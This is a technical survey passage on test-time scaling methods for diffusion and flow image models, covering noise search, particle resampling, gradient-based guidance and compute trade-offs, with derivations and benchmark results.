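A second danger, specific to noise, is that a search that keeps adding perturbations makes the noise vector longer. SDXL, a widely used text-to-image model, starts each picture from 65,536 random numbers. Their combined length (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 256, and it varies by only about 0.7 between fresh draws. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 twenty times raises the length to about 280, and the network was not trained on such inputs. The mixing rule above avoids this, and so does rescaling the noise after each move.

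### Choosing the noise added at each step

A stochastic sampler adds fresh noise at each step, so there is much more to search. *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models via Noise Trajectory Search* (Ramesh and Mardani, 2025) treats sampling as a game with one move per step. The state is the prompt and the partly denoised picture, the move is a choice of noise, and the only reward is the score of the finished picture. Choosing among N noises at each of T steps gives a tree with N^T paths, or about 69 billion for four noises and 18 steps.

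*Monte Carlo tree search* samples this tree. Each simulation follows a path down from the current picture, completes the picture with random choices, scores it and credits the score to every choice along the path. After enough simulations, the search fixes the most promising choice and starts again from there. Because it scores finished pictures, it avoids the errors of the clean estimate. But the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of steps, and it can only choose among the noises drawn at the start.

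Ramesh and Mardani therefore simplified the problem with *ε-greedy search*, which chooses the noise at each step by scoring the one-step clean estimate, ignoring how the choice affects later steps. At each step it runs 20 rounds of local search with four candidates per round. Each candidate has a 40% chance of being fresh noise, and otherwise comes from near the current pivot.

These methods were tested on a small ImageNet model with 18 steps. The score was the probability that a classifier gave to the requested class.

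| Method | Classifier score | Function evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 18 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.55 | 72 |
| Zero-order search at every step | 0.63 | 1,440 |
| Tree search | 0.97 | 3,888 |
| ε-greedy search | 0.99 | 1,440 |

With the same budget, purely local search scored 0.63, and mixing in fresh draws raised this to 0.99. Ramesh and Mardani explain that a random pivot usually lies too far from the good noises for small moves to reach them, but a few fresh draws can land close enough for small moves to work. In their records, fresh draws gave the best results throughout the earliest steps, and small moves helped mainly in the middle, where the score was also most sensitive to changes in the picture.

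The table is weaker evidence about best-of-N, because best-of-4 had a twentieth of ε-greedy search's budget. Ramesh and Mardani report separately that ε-greedy search improved fastest of the methods as compute grew. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it raised the CLIP score from 0.246 to 0.297, compared with 0.289 for tree search. The evaluation counts they list for that test are for an 18-step sampler, but the model took 50 steps, so the counts understate the compute used.

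When Ramesh and Mardani scored pictures only by brightness, ε-greedy search raised the average from 0.50 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is pure white. Pictures that bright are nearly blank. Ramesh and Mardani note that the best noises need not be typical of the Gaussian distribution, and that repeated small moves can take the search outside that distribution.

### Resampling a group of particles

Unlike most noise search, particle resampling has an explicit target, the reward-tilted distribution. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) calls its version Feynman–Kac steering, after a formula that connects random paths with weighted averages.

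The method runs k samples, called particles, through a stochastic sampler and pauses at a series of checkpoints. At checkpoint j, it gives each particle a weight:

weight = G_j · p(x_j | x_(j−1)) / τ(x_j | x_(j−1))

Here p is the base model's probability of moving the particle from its previous state to its current one, and τ is the same probability under the sampler that was used. If that sampler is the base model, the two cancel. Otherwise their ratio corrects for the difference, so the method can also use a sampler that follows the scorer's gradient. The remaining factor G, the *potential*, makes the weight depend on the score. The method then draws k particles with replacement, in proportion to their weights, and continues the copies with different noise.

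Singhal and colleagues allow any potentials whose product over all the checkpoints equals exp(λ · score of the finished sample), which is the factor in the tilted distribution. One natural choice uses the change in score:

G_j = exp(λ · (s_j − s_(j−1))), with s_0 = 0

Multiplying these together cancels every intermediate score and leaves only the last. Taking the difference also prevents a particle that has already gained copies for a high score from gaining more at the next checkpoint for the same score.

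For example, with λ = 4, four bicycle pictures whose clean estimates score 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4 at the first checkpoint have chances of 4%, 14%, 72% and 10% of being selected on each draw, so the third picture gets almost three of the four places on average. At the next checkpoint, a copy of it that still scores 0.9 has a weight of 1, and one that has fallen to 0.7 has a weight of 0.45.

*Multifidelity Computer Model Emulation Via Diffusion Model Steering and Targeted Maximum Likelihood* (2026), which reimplements the method, reports that Singhal and colleagues used 2 to 16 particles for images and resampled about every 20 steps. It also reports that implementations often return only the highest-scoring particle at the end, which favors high scores more strongly than the tilted distribution does.

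The best argument for resampling is its performance on rare outcomes. Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic language, which can be useful for testing safeguards. The base model produced toxic text 0.3% of the time. Under the N-fold ceiling, best-of-8 could raise this to at most 2.4%, but Feynman–Kac steering, a resampling method, reached 64.7% with eight particles. Resampling can exceed the ceiling because it builds up a rare property in stages.

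Singhal and colleagues tested image generation on GenEval, a benchmark of 553 prompts that checks objects, counts, colours and positions. Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has 0.8 billion parameters, scored higher with three particles than a fine-tuned version of SDXL, which has 2.6 billion, and used less compute.

The particles can collapse onto one sample, which leaves the search without alternatives. In the bicycle example, there is a 26% chance that all four places go to the third picture at the first checkpoint. A smaller λ helps, but resampling also removes particles by chance. Even with equal weights every time, all four would descend from a single ancestor after about six rounds on average. Fresh noise can still make the copies differ, but late in sampling the layout has settled and only details can change, so the group contains four versions of one picture.

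Other methods make the collapse more or less severe. SVDD (soft value-based decoding in diffusion models) draws several possible next states at every step and replaces them all with copies of the one with the highest estimated score. Singhal and colleagues point out that this reduces diversity and corresponds to an infinite λ. DAS also uses weighted resampling to steer towards a scorer. These particle methods need noise during sampling, because exact copies would stay identical in a deterministic sampler. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025) adapts the approach to flow models, which usually run deterministically.

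Early selection also depends on early scores, which are unreliable. Gourabathina, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling*, found that Feynman–Kac steering with four particles scored slightly lower on GenEval than best-of-4 with the same number of network calls (61.4 against 63.0 for SDXL, and 53.0 against 53.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.4). They attribute this to the one-step clean estimate, which may not yet show whether the image will contain three birds or four.

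Their own method, TrailMix, changes two things. It makes a quick draft from each particle with a few coarse denoising steps and scores the draft instead of the one-step estimate. It also sets λ separately for each prompt and checkpoint, as the smallest value at which the weighted average score reaches a chosen target. An easy prompt therefore gets little steering and keeps more of its particles. The weight becomes

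exp(λ_now · s_now − λ_before · s_before)

With four particles, TrailMix scored 69.4 on SDXL, about the same as best-of-8 at 69.2, with 928 network calls instead of 1,600. It needed 12 score evaluations instead of 8, which matters if the scorer is a large model. With two particles, it did worse than both best-of-N and ordinary Feynman–Kac steering, because so small a group leaves little to choose from.

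### Better neighbourhoods

By 2026, the early local searches had a mixed record. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) gave each method 200 scored pictures per prompt. Best-of-N beat both zero-order search and search over paths on SDXL and FLUX.1-dev with all five scorers tested. The newer methods try to make local moves more effective by changing which moves the search makes, how large they are, or when it makes them.

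Ye and colleagues attribute the problem to changes in the noise that barely affect the picture. A grid of noise contains broad patterns, which vary slowly across the picture, and fine grain, which changes from one cell to the next. When they altered the broad patterns in the starting noise, the picture's layout changed a great deal, but an equally large change to the fine grain had almost no visible effect.

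They explain this by noting that natural images vary much more at broad scales than at fine ones. While the picture is still noisy, a good denoiser keeps the patterns that stand out from the noise and suppresses the rest, so fine-scale changes are lost during denoising. They derive from an idealised denoiser of this kind that sensitivity falls as a power of the frequency, and measurements on SDXL over 100 prompts fit this prediction.

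Their method, spectral evolution search, splits the starting noise into broad and fine parts with a wavelet transform, freezes the fine part and searches only the broad one. For SDXL this reduces 65,536 numbers to 256. It then uses the cross-entropy method:

1. Draw a batch of candidates from a bell curve, with a separate mean and variance for each of the 256 numbers.
2. Add the frozen fine part to each, generate the pictures and score them.
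3. Take the best candidates so far and shift the means and variances towards theirs, keeping part of the old values so that the search doesn't narrow too soon.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then draw the final noise from the adjusted bell curve.

On FLUX, the ImageReward score was 1.02 without search, 1.54 with zero-order search, 1.67 with best-of-N and 1.79 with spectral search. Spectral search's lead over best-of-N is modest at this budget, but it grew on SDXL when the budget was extended to 1,000 pictures. Best-of-N levelled off after about 200, while spectral search kept improving.

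The ablations show that the method needs both of its parts. On SDXL with the Aesthetic scorer, the full method scored 6.49, random search over only the broad patterns scored 6.28, and the same evolving search over all the noise scored 5.96. Adapting over all the noise did worse than best-of-N, which doesn't adapt and scored 6.35 in the main comparison, because two hundred pictures are too few to learn 65,536 means.

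Running the search on drafts, made with a distilled four-step model for SDXL and ten steps for flow models, cut the running time by about 85%. The drafts only have to be good enough to rank the candidates in roughly the right order.

Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, focus on how far each search step moves. In their view, random search only explores and zero-order search only refines. Their method spends about 20% of the budget on random search, then centres a *trust region* on each of the best few noises. Each region is a box from which the method draws new candidates, which change only a random subset of the noise values. The box becomes 1.5 times as wide after a run of improvements and shrinks after a run of failures. After each batch, all the boxes move to the best noises found anywhere, so compute gradually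 shifts from exploring several regions to refining the best.

Trust regions come from Bayesian optimisation, which normally also fits a statistical model to predict the scores of untried points. Schweiger and colleagues dropped that model because it did not help. The relation between noise and score is too irregular to predict from a few hundred examples. Their method treats both the generator and the scorer as black boxes and scores candidates in parallel batches, which suits scorers that need a lot of compute, such as those for molecules and proteins. They report better samples at equal compute than earlier noise searches and than methods that search the whole noise sequence.

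*Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents reward-guided trajectory scaling, which estimates a search direction from scores that zero-order search discards. The method alternates coarse and fine rounds. A coarse round makes three random neighbours of the current noise and compares their scores with the current noise's score. It then adds up the three changes to the noise, each weighted by how much it raised or lowered the score, to estimate which direction increases the score without computing a derivative. A fine round makes three more neighbours that lean towards this direction. If the best of them scores higher than the current noise, the search moves there. Otherwise, it restarts from fresh noise. All the neighbours keep the length of the original noise vector, for the reason given above.

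After choosing the starting noise, Dai and colleagues also search the noise added during sampling, but at only six steps. To pick these steps, they record the partly denoised pictures, reduce each to three coordinates, and find where the resulting path bends most sharply, which is mostly in the middle. On FLUX with 1,000 evaluations, the method scored 0.754 on GenEval, compared with 0.710 for best-of-N, 0.717 for zero-order search and 0.721 for Feynman–Kac steering. The search used ImageReward, not GenEval, so this gain is more convincing than a higher ImageReward score would be.

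Searching at every step scored lower than searching only the starting noise. With the same 1,000 evaluations, ImageReward was 1.420 when the search covered only the starting noise, 1.407 when it covered the starting noise and every later step, and 1.470 with the six chosen steps. Dai and colleagues think that interfering in the early steps disrupts the layout while it is forming. A fixed budget spread over all the steps also leaves fewer evaluations for each one, and their comparison does not separate the two explanations.

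## The case for steering with the scorer's gradient

A search over noise finds by trial which changes raise the score. If the scorer is a neural network, its derivative gives this information directly. One backward pass through the scorer and the generator gives the rate of change of the score with respect to every entry of the noise (65,536 entries for SDXL), whereas scoring one altered noise gives a single number.

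Steering with the scorer's gradient should help most when high-scoring outputs are rare. *NoiseTilt* (Hwang, Min and colleagues, 2026) argues that selecting among random draws takes far too many samples when the high-scoring pictures lie where the base model puts little probability. Take the simplified setting from the local search example, in which the score depends on the noise through a single number that follows a standard normal distribution. Only about one draw in 10²³ has a value above 10, but someone who knows the right direction can move any ordinary draw 10 units along it. This lengthens an SDXL noise vector from about 256 to about 256.2, well within the variation between fresh draws, and the move is short compared with the distance between two random draws, which is about 362. In this setting, every ordinary draw has high-scoring noise nearby, and the hard part is finding the direction.

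### The exact guidance term

The ideal form of gradient guidance has an exact formula. Write x for a finished picture and y for a noisy version of it at noise level σ:

y = x + σ · ε

where ε is standard Gaussian noise. (Dividing the earlier mixture x(t) by t gives this form, with σ = (1 − t)/t.) Let p(y) be the probability density of the noisy picture under the base model. A sampler needs only the gradient of log p(y), the direction in which noisy pictures become more probable. Papers on diffusion call this gradient the score function, although it has nothing to do with a scorer, so *density gradient* is a safer name. A classical result, Tweedie's formula, ties it to the clean estimate m(y):

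m(y) = y + σ² · ∇ log p(y)

A network that predicts the clean picture therefore also supplies the density gradient. A sampler that follows a distribution's density gradients from the highest noise level to the lowest produces samples from that distribution. Knowing the density gradients of the reward-tilted distribution is therefore enough to sample from it.

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, derive them in three steps. First, add noise to the tilted distribution:

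pλ(y) = (1/Z) · ∫ p(x) · exp(λ · r(x)) · p(y | x) dx

Bayes' rule then allows p(x) · p(y | x) to be replaced by p(y) · p(x | y), and p(y) comes out of the integral:

pλ(y) = (1/Z) · p(y) · E[exp(λ · r(x)) | y]

Finally, take logarithms and differentiate with respect to y. Z is a constant, so it drops out:

∇ log pλ(y) = ∇ log p(y) + ∇ log E[exp(λ · r(x)) | y]

The first term on the right is the base model's density gradient, and the second is the exact guidance term. Adding the guidance term at every step makes the base model's sampler draw from the reward-tilted distribution, apart from the error of taking finitely many steps. The starting noise can stay the same because the two distributions are practically identical at the highest noise level.

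### Why nobody can compute it

The expectation covers too many possible pictures to calculate exactly. The obvious way to estimate it is to finish the picture several times with a stochastic sampler, score the results and average the exponentials. With a 30-step sampler and 16 of these rollouts after every step, the rollouts take 16 · (29 + 28 + … + 1) = 6,960 function evaluations, compared with 30 for an ordinary picture. Newer methods shorten the rollouts, but Kim, Shin and colleagues point out that these methods still need some at every step.

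The estimate is also least useful when good completions are rare, which is when guidance matters most. If one completion in 1,000 contains the requested object, 16 rollouts miss it 98% of the time. All 16 scores are then low, and the estimate doesn't indicate which direction to steer.

### Scoring the clean estimate

The usual shortcut, scoring the clean estimate, moves the average inside the scorer:

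log E[exp(λ · r(x)) | y] ≈ λ · r(m(y))

Each sampling step then becomes

y_next = μ(y) + λ_t · ∇ r(m(y)) + c · ε

where μ(y) is the mean of the ordinary step, c is the size of the fresh noise and λ_t sets the strength of guidance at that step. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) introduced this form in 2023 for restoring damaged pictures, with the fit to the damaged original as the score. Universal guidance applied it to neural scorers, and FreeDoM repeats the guided step several times within a range of noise levels.

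Computing ∇ r(m(y)) takes a backward pass through the scorer, the decoder that turns the generator's compressed picture into pixels, and the whole generator. The pass through the generator uses the most compute, but it restricts the shortcut to changing features that still vary among the possible finished pictures. This is because the derivative of the clean estimate with respect to y equals the covariance of those pictures divided by σ². Early in sampling, the shortcut can move the bicycle to the other side of the door, but near the end it can only adjust details.

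A one-dimensional example shows what the approximation gets wrong. Suppose a door has a single colour value x, which is +1 for blue and −1 for red, and the base model produces the two equally often. The scorer gives blue 1, red 0 and anything in between a proportional value, so r(x) = (1 + x)/2. At noise level σ = 1 the clean estimate is tanh(y). With λ = 5, the exact term and the shortcut are:

| Noisy value y | Chance that the door ends up blue | Exact guidance | Shortcut |
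|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.8% | 1.43 | 0.18 |
| −1 | 12% | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.99 | 2.50 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.24 | 1.05 |

At y = 0 the shortcut is too strong. By Tweedie's formula, adding guidance g to the density gradient moves the clean estimate by σ² · g. The exact term moves the estimate from 0, a purple door, to 0.99, almost exactly a blue one. The shortcut moves it to 2.5, which matches no door's colour. A higher λ makes this worse, because at y = 0 the exact term is tanh(λ/2), which never exceeds 1, while the shortcut is λ/2, which has no limit. Kim, Shin and colleagues find the same pattern in general, with an error that grows in proportion to λ. In their image tests, strong universal guidance produced unnatural pictures.

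At y = −2 the shortcut is eight times too weak. The model assigns almost all the probability to a red door, so small changes in y barely affect the clean estimate and the scorer's derivative nearly vanishes. This matters for the claim about rare outputs, because the exact term is large when a good outcome is possible but unlikely, while the shortcut gives almost no guidance.

The shortcut can also push even when every possible output has the same score. Suppose the scorer gives stronger colours higher scores, with r(x) = x². Every finished door scores 1, so the exact guidance is zero everywhere. But a purple clean estimate scores less than 1, so at y = 0.5 the shortcut pushes with a strength of 3.6, about a hundred times the base model's own density gradient there.

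### Optimising the starting noise

Gradient noise optimisation avoids the clean estimate by scoring the finished picture:

1. Draw a starting noise, run a deterministic sampler to the end and score the picture.
2. Differentiate the score back through the scorer, the decoder and every sampling step, down to the starting noise.
3. Move the noise a small step in the direction that raises the score.
4. Correct the noise so that it still resembles a Gaussian draw, and repeat.

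Optimising the starting noise with the scorer's gradient takes 1,500 forward and 1,500 backward passes through the generator if there are 30 sampling steps and 50 rounds. It also takes a lot of memory, because the backward pass needs the intermediate results of every step. DOODL (2023) uses an invertible sampler, so it can recompute those results instead of storing them. ReNO (2024) uses generators that make an image in one step, so it only has to differentiate through that step. Direct noise optimisation (DNO) differentiates through a sampler with many steps.

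The fourth step is necessary because repeated changes can make the noise vector too long, as in local search. The simplest remedy is a penalty on unusual lengths. In d dimensions, the length L of a Gaussian vector has a density proportional to L^(d−1) · exp(−L²/2), so one can add the logarithm of that density to the objective:

(d − 1) · ln L − L²/2

This is largest at L = √(d − 1), or about 256 for SDXL, and it falls off quickly on either side.

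A vector can have the right length without being typical, though. If all 65,536 entries equal 1, the length is exactly 256, but the vector is a flat field with no randomness. For this reason, as Hwang and colleagues note, DNO also penalises unusual spatial patterns. How well such penalties prevent reward exploitation is a separate question.

Noise optimisation climbs towards a local maximum of the score rather than sampling from the reward-tilted distribution, and the number and size of the steps determine how far it gets. Noise can look typical even when the method has moved far from the base model. By Mroueh's limit, any method that raises the average to 10 in the one-direction example must move at least 50 nats from the base model, whereas best-of-1,000 moves at most 5.9.

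### Putting the gradient into the added noise

Hwang and colleagues apply the same concern about typical noise to ordinary guidance. In a stochastic sampler, the network expects each new state to equal the mean of the step plus Gaussian noise. Rearranging the guided update shows the noise that the network actually receives:

(y_next − μ(y))/c = ε + (λ_t/c) · ∇ r(m(y))

The second term is not Gaussian, because a scorer's gradient has structure, such as a bright patch where the bicycle should be. The network was never trained on noise with such a patch. The mismatch grows with guidance strength, and over many steps it can push the sample into states that training did not cover.

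Their method, NoiseTilt, leaves the mean alone and mixes the gradient into the noise:

noise = √ρ · w + √(1 − ρ) · ε

Here ε is fresh Gaussian noise, ρ is a strength between 0 and 1, and w is the gradient after *whitening*, which makes it statistically similar to Gaussian noise. The square roots keep the variance at one, as in the mixing rule for local search.

The whitening operation relies on sorted Gaussian values being very predictable. It cuts the gradient into tiles, sorts the values within each tile, and then sorts across tiles, first among the smallest values, then among the second-smallest, and so on. For real Gaussian noise, each sorted entry almost always falls in a narrow range that can be worked out in advance. The operation clips any entry outside its 99.99% range and then returns every value to its original place. Hwang and colleagues prove that this gives the nearest vector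 that satisfies all the ranges. They repeat the operation on the averages and energies of the tiles, and again after transformations that expose spatial patterns. Real Gaussian noise passes through almost unchanged, while a structured gradient loses its patch but keeps some of its direction.

A single draw can replace many because the gradient can move the noise much further in the scorer's preferred direction than selection does. Choosing the best of 16 random noises at a step moves the noise 1.77 standard deviations in that direction on average. If whitening leaves a cosine of 0.5 between w and the original gradient, then with 65,536 entries and ρ = 0.01, the mixture moves about 0.1 · 0.5 · 256 = 12.8 standard deviations, though only 1% of its variance comes from the gradient. Consistent with this, one NoiseTilt sample reached a higher aesthetic score than any of the rival methods did with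 twenty times as many function evaluations.

Hwang and colleagues describe the result as compatible with the pretrained model, which is true of the statistics they check. It is not true of the KL divergence. Given the current state, the ordinary noise has a mean of zero and a variance of one in each entry. The NoiseTilt noise has a mean of √ρ · w and a variance of 1 − ρ. If w has the length of a typical noise vector, the divergence between them at one step is

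−(d/2) · ln(1 − ρ)

which is 329 nats for d = 65,536 and ρ = 0.01. The finished pictures may differ by much less, because later steps can erase differences in the noise. Still, whitening gives no guarantee like the N-fold ceiling of best-of-N. The method also scores the clean estimate, so it inherits the errors in the table above. Whitening changes how the signal enters the sampler, and a wrong signal stays wrong.

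### Shortening the backward pass

A second refinement aims at the compute that the backward pass takes. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, start from a technique that most text-to-image models already use. In classifier-free guidance, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

v_guided = v + w · (v − v_ref)

Here v is the prediction with the prompt, v_ref is the reference prediction without it, and w is now a number that sets the strength. Other methods use a deliberately damaged prediction as the reference, which improves the picture in general but can't target a particular scorer. RadAG uses a reference that scores lower than v, so moving away from it raises the score.

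To make this reference, RadAG changes the network's *attention* in one late block. Attention is the mechanism by which each patch of the picture gathers information from other patches and from the words of the prompt, and a table of numbers, the attention logits, sets how much it takes from each. The method works as follows at every step:

1. Run the network, compute the clean estimate and score it.
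2. Differentiate the score with respect to the logits of the chosen block, and stop there.
3. Shift the logits slightly in the direction that lowers the score.
4. Rerun only the chosen block and the later ones to get v_ref, then apply the formula above.

This raises the score, and the proof is short. Let g be the gradient of the score with respect to the logits, and g̃ its normalised version. Subtracting α · g̃ from the logits lowers the score of the reference by about Δ = α · ⟨g, g̃⟩. Normalising only removes averages and rescales, so Δ cannot be negative. For small α, the prediction changes in proportion to the logits, so moving it w times as far in the opposite direction raises the score by about w · Δ. Jeon and Kim show that the remaining error is of order α².

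The proof covers only small changes and only the score of the clean estimate. It doesn't guarantee that the finished picture will score higher, and the scorer must still be differentiable.

Jeon and Kim also tested whether attention is a sensible place to intervene. In pictures generated from 100 captions, they took a patch on an object and found the logits to which the score was most sensitive. Of these, 55% pointed to places on the same object, although the object covered only 15% of the picture on average. In FLUX.2-klein-4B, an image model with 25 blocks, changing the logits of the fourth block from the end raised the score more than changing those of an earlier block. Intervening there also takes the least compute, because the backward pass through the generator is about six times faster than a full one.

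RadAG reached a higher target score than DPS, FreeDoM and NoiseTilt in all four combinations of model and scorer. These models take only four steps to make an image, so the result may not hold for samplers that take many more steps.

### Steering without a derivative

The backward pass can go altogether, because the exact guidance term does not require the scorer's derivative. Kim and colleagues prove this in their paper on Best-of-N Guidance. By Bayes' rule, the expectation in the guidance term is a ratio:

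E[exp(λ · r(x)) | y] = A(y)/p(y), where A(y) = ∫ p(x) · p(y | x) · exp(λ · r(x)) dx

The variable y appears inside the integral only in the Gaussian p(y | x), and the gradient of the logarithm of that Gaussian is (x − y)/σ². Differentiating log A(y) therefore gives a weighted average of (x − y)/σ² over the possible finished pictures, where high-scoring pictures count for more. That is (tilted mean − y)/σ². Differentiating log p(y) gives the same expression with the ordinary mean, m(y). Subtracting one from the other leaves

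exact guidance = (tilted mean − m(y))/σ²

The weights depend on the scorer's values but don't require its gradient, so an object counter or a physics simulation works as well as a neural network. The formula also explains the limit in the door example. The tilted mean is an average of real doors, so it can never be bluer than a real blue door, and the exact guidance at y = 0 cannot exceed 1.

What remains is to estimate the tilted mean from samples. Draw finished pictures x_i from any convenient distribution q and average them with weights proportional to

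(p(x_i | y)/q(x_i)) · exp(λ · r(x_i))

If the samples come from the base model itself, Bayes' rule reduces the first factor to a measure of how close x_i is to y, and the weights become proportional to

exp(λ · r(x_i) − |y − x_i|²/(2σ²))

LiDAR, the method of Kim, Shin and colleagues, uses this version. Before the main run, it makes and scores a batch of rough drafts for the prompt, typically 50 of about five steps each. At every step of the main run, it computes two weighted averages of the drafts, one with the scores and one without, and adds their difference divided by σ². This pulls the picture towards the high-scoring drafts and away from the low-scoring ones. In the door example, two drafts, one blue and one red, give a guidance of 0.99 at y = 0, the exact value.

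Real pictures are harder because squared distances add up over thousands of numbers. When the noise is low, one draft is usually so much closer to y than the others that it takes nearly all the weight in both averages, and the difference between the averages vanishes. This is probably why Kim, Shin and colleagues set λ to 5,000, compared with 5 in the door example. They also prove that the error from rough drafts shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of draft steps, and that more drafts reduce the random error.

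But LiDAR can steer only towards properties that appear in its drafts. If the base model produces a property in 0.3% of its pictures, the chance that at least one of 50 drafts has it is 14%. Working without the scorer's gradient lets the method use any scorer, but it also loses most of the gradient's advantage on rare outputs.

### Where selection and steering meet

Kim and colleagues remove the drafts as well. Their method, Best-of-N Guidance, runs N pictures together, called particles as before, and uses their clean estimates in place of drafts:

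1. Compute the clean estimate of every particle and score it.
2. Find the particle with the highest score and call its clean estimate m_best.
3. Add (m_best − m_i)/σ² to the density gradient of each particle i, multiplied by a guidance scale.
4. Take the sampling step, and repeat while guidance is switched on.

At a scale of 1, this replaces every particle's clean estimate with that of the best particle. The best particle gets no guidance because its difference is zero. The others keep their own noisy states, so unlike in particle resampling, no particle is dropped or copied.

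The link to best-of-N comes from the weights. Compare any sample i with the highest-scoring one. The ratio of their weights is

C_i · exp(λ · (r_i − r_best))

where C_i depends on how well each sample fits the noisy picture but not on λ. Since r_i is lower than r_best, the ratio goes to zero as λ grows, and the best sample ends up with all the weight. If all C_i are equal, the best of the four bicycle pictures in the resampling example goes from 72% of the weight at λ = 4 to 99.96% at λ = 20. The tilted mean then becomes the best sample, and the guidance formula becomes the one in step 3. Picking a winner is therefore the limiting case of weighted steering, and Best-of-N Guidance makes that choice during sampling instead of after it.

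The method guides only during a short window, when the clean estimate is reliable enough to score and the layout can still change. Kim and colleagues place this window where the clean estimate's score reaches a correlation of about 0.6 with the final score. For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 100 steps, this means four steps starting at step 40. With four particles, guidance there raised the GenEval score of the selected picture from 0.532 to 0.559. Guidance at steps 20, 60 or 80 left it slightly below the unguided result. The later windows still raised ImageReward, the scorer, so late guidance improved the picture's measured appeal without correcting its content.

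Kim and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the theory. The weighting formula assumes finished samples, but the clean estimates are averages. It also assumes that the particles follow the base model's distribution, which they no longer do once guidance has moved them. A third gap follows from the limit itself, where C_i drops out and every particle moves toward the winner, even if the winner fits that particle's current noisy state badly.

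A soft version keeps λ finite and gives each particle its own weighted target. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising λ from 100 to 10,000 increased the average ImageReward of the four pictures from 0.001 to 0.595 but reduced their diversity from 0.313 to 0.214. At λ = 5,000, the soft version reached 0.564 with a diversity of 0.234, slightly better on both than the hard version's main setting, which gave 0.506 and 0.224. The two runs may have used different guidance scales, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that all-or-nothing selection discards useful information from the other particles.

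## How much each method gains for its compute

Selection relies on the base model producing a good output by chance, which takes 1/p independent draws on average if each draw succeeds with probability p. Gradient guidance doesn't rely on chance in this way, but each guided sampling step takes as long as several ordinary steps and needs much more memory. Which method is more efficient therefore depends mostly on how rare the wanted output is, and also on whether one counts network calls, seconds, memory or calls to the scorer.

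### The price of a rare output

A model that produces a correct bicycle picture 20% of the time needs five samples on average to get one, and an output that the model produces once in 1,000 samples takes 1,000 on average. A user who fixes N in advance needs more samples to be confident of a success. If each sample succeeds with a small probability p, then N = 1/p gives only about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about 3/p samples.

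If a sample from the base model passes with probability p, drawing until one passes takes 1/p draws on average and moves the output distribution ln(1/p) nats from the base model in KL divergence. The average number of draws is therefore the exponential of the KL divergence, so each extra nat multiplies it by about 2.7. Gradient guidance takes the same number of steps however far it moves the distribution.

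In the bell-curve example, the base model draws one number from the standard normal distribution, and that number is the score. The table compares ideal guidance, which shifts the whole curve to centre it on a target, with drawing samples until one passes that target.

| Target score | Draws needed on average | KL divergence, selection (nats) | KL divergence, guidance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
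| 3 | 741 | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 32,000 | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 15.1 | 12.5 |
| 6 | 1.0 billion | 20.7 | 18.0 |

At a target score of 6, selection needs about a billion draws, or 30 billion network calls with a 30-step sampler. Best-of-N with N at one billion has an average score of 6.1 and ends 19.7 nats from the base model, while guidance ends 18 nats away. Guidance therefore saves an enormous amount of compute but ends almost as far from the base model. Best-of-N can make a flaw at most N times as common, but that limit gives no protection when N is a billion.

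If a backward pass takes as long as three forward passes, a guided sample takes as long as four ordinary ones. Half of the guided samples fall below the target, so a user needs two on average, which take as long as eight ordinary samples, whatever the target. Selection therefore takes less compute when p, the chance that an ordinary sample reaches the target, is above one in eight, and guidance takes less when p is lower. At a target score of 6, selection takes more than 100 million times as much compute as guidance.

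This example favors gradient guidance because the usual shortcut of scoring the clean estimate gives exactly the right guidance here. In the blue-door example, the same shortcut gave only an eighth of the right guidance when blue was unlikely, and unlikely outcomes are also where selection takes so much compute.

The compute that selection needs also grows exponentially with the gain in score in real generators. Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, made 500 pictures for each of 200 prompts and calculated the expected best score among k of them. That score rose with the logarithm of k for all three scorers they tried, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the number of pictures needed by the same factor.

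### Searching the noise with and without a gradient

Ma and colleagues tested the effect of using the gradient by comparing their zero-order search with gradient-based noise optimisation on ImageNet. Both methods used the same generator and the same scorer, an image classifier. They rescaled the noise to its normal length after each gradient step and roughly matched the step sizes of the two searches.

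To save memory, Ma and colleagues recomputed intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them. They counted a backward pass as about three forward passes, though elsewhere they counted a whole gradient iteration as three plain ones, a slightly lower estimate. With compute matched this way, the gradient search converged faster but had no significant advantage as the budget grew. It also used more memory, and they expect it to scale worse to large models.

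If the score rose steadily in one direction, the best of four random steps would gain only 1.03/√d as much as one gradient step of the same length, where d is the number of noise values. That is about a sixtieth for the 4,096 values of the ImageNet model, so the gradient should have won easily even though it takes more compute. The score probably stopped rising after a short distance in any one direction, or both searches soon reached noise whose classifier score could hardly go higher. The generator was already given the class to draw, so high-scoring pictures weren't rare to begin with.

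Ma and colleagues concede that the gradient can work better for more fine-grained objectives, such as image editing, inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture) and inverse problems like recovering a sharp photograph from a blurred one. The 1/p law explains why. If a picture has to satisfy 100 independent requirements and the base model meets each of them half the time, p is about 10⁻³⁰, so finding one such picture would take about 10³⁰ draws. A gradient carries information about all 100 requirements at once and can correct each separately.

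### What a count of network calls leaves out

A count of network calls leaves out the backward pass and the work of turning a half-finished sample into a picture and scoring it. Kim and colleagues timed one guided step of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each picture, the generator took 15 milliseconds, the pixel decoder 33, conversion to an ordinary image format 10, and the ImageReward scorer 14.

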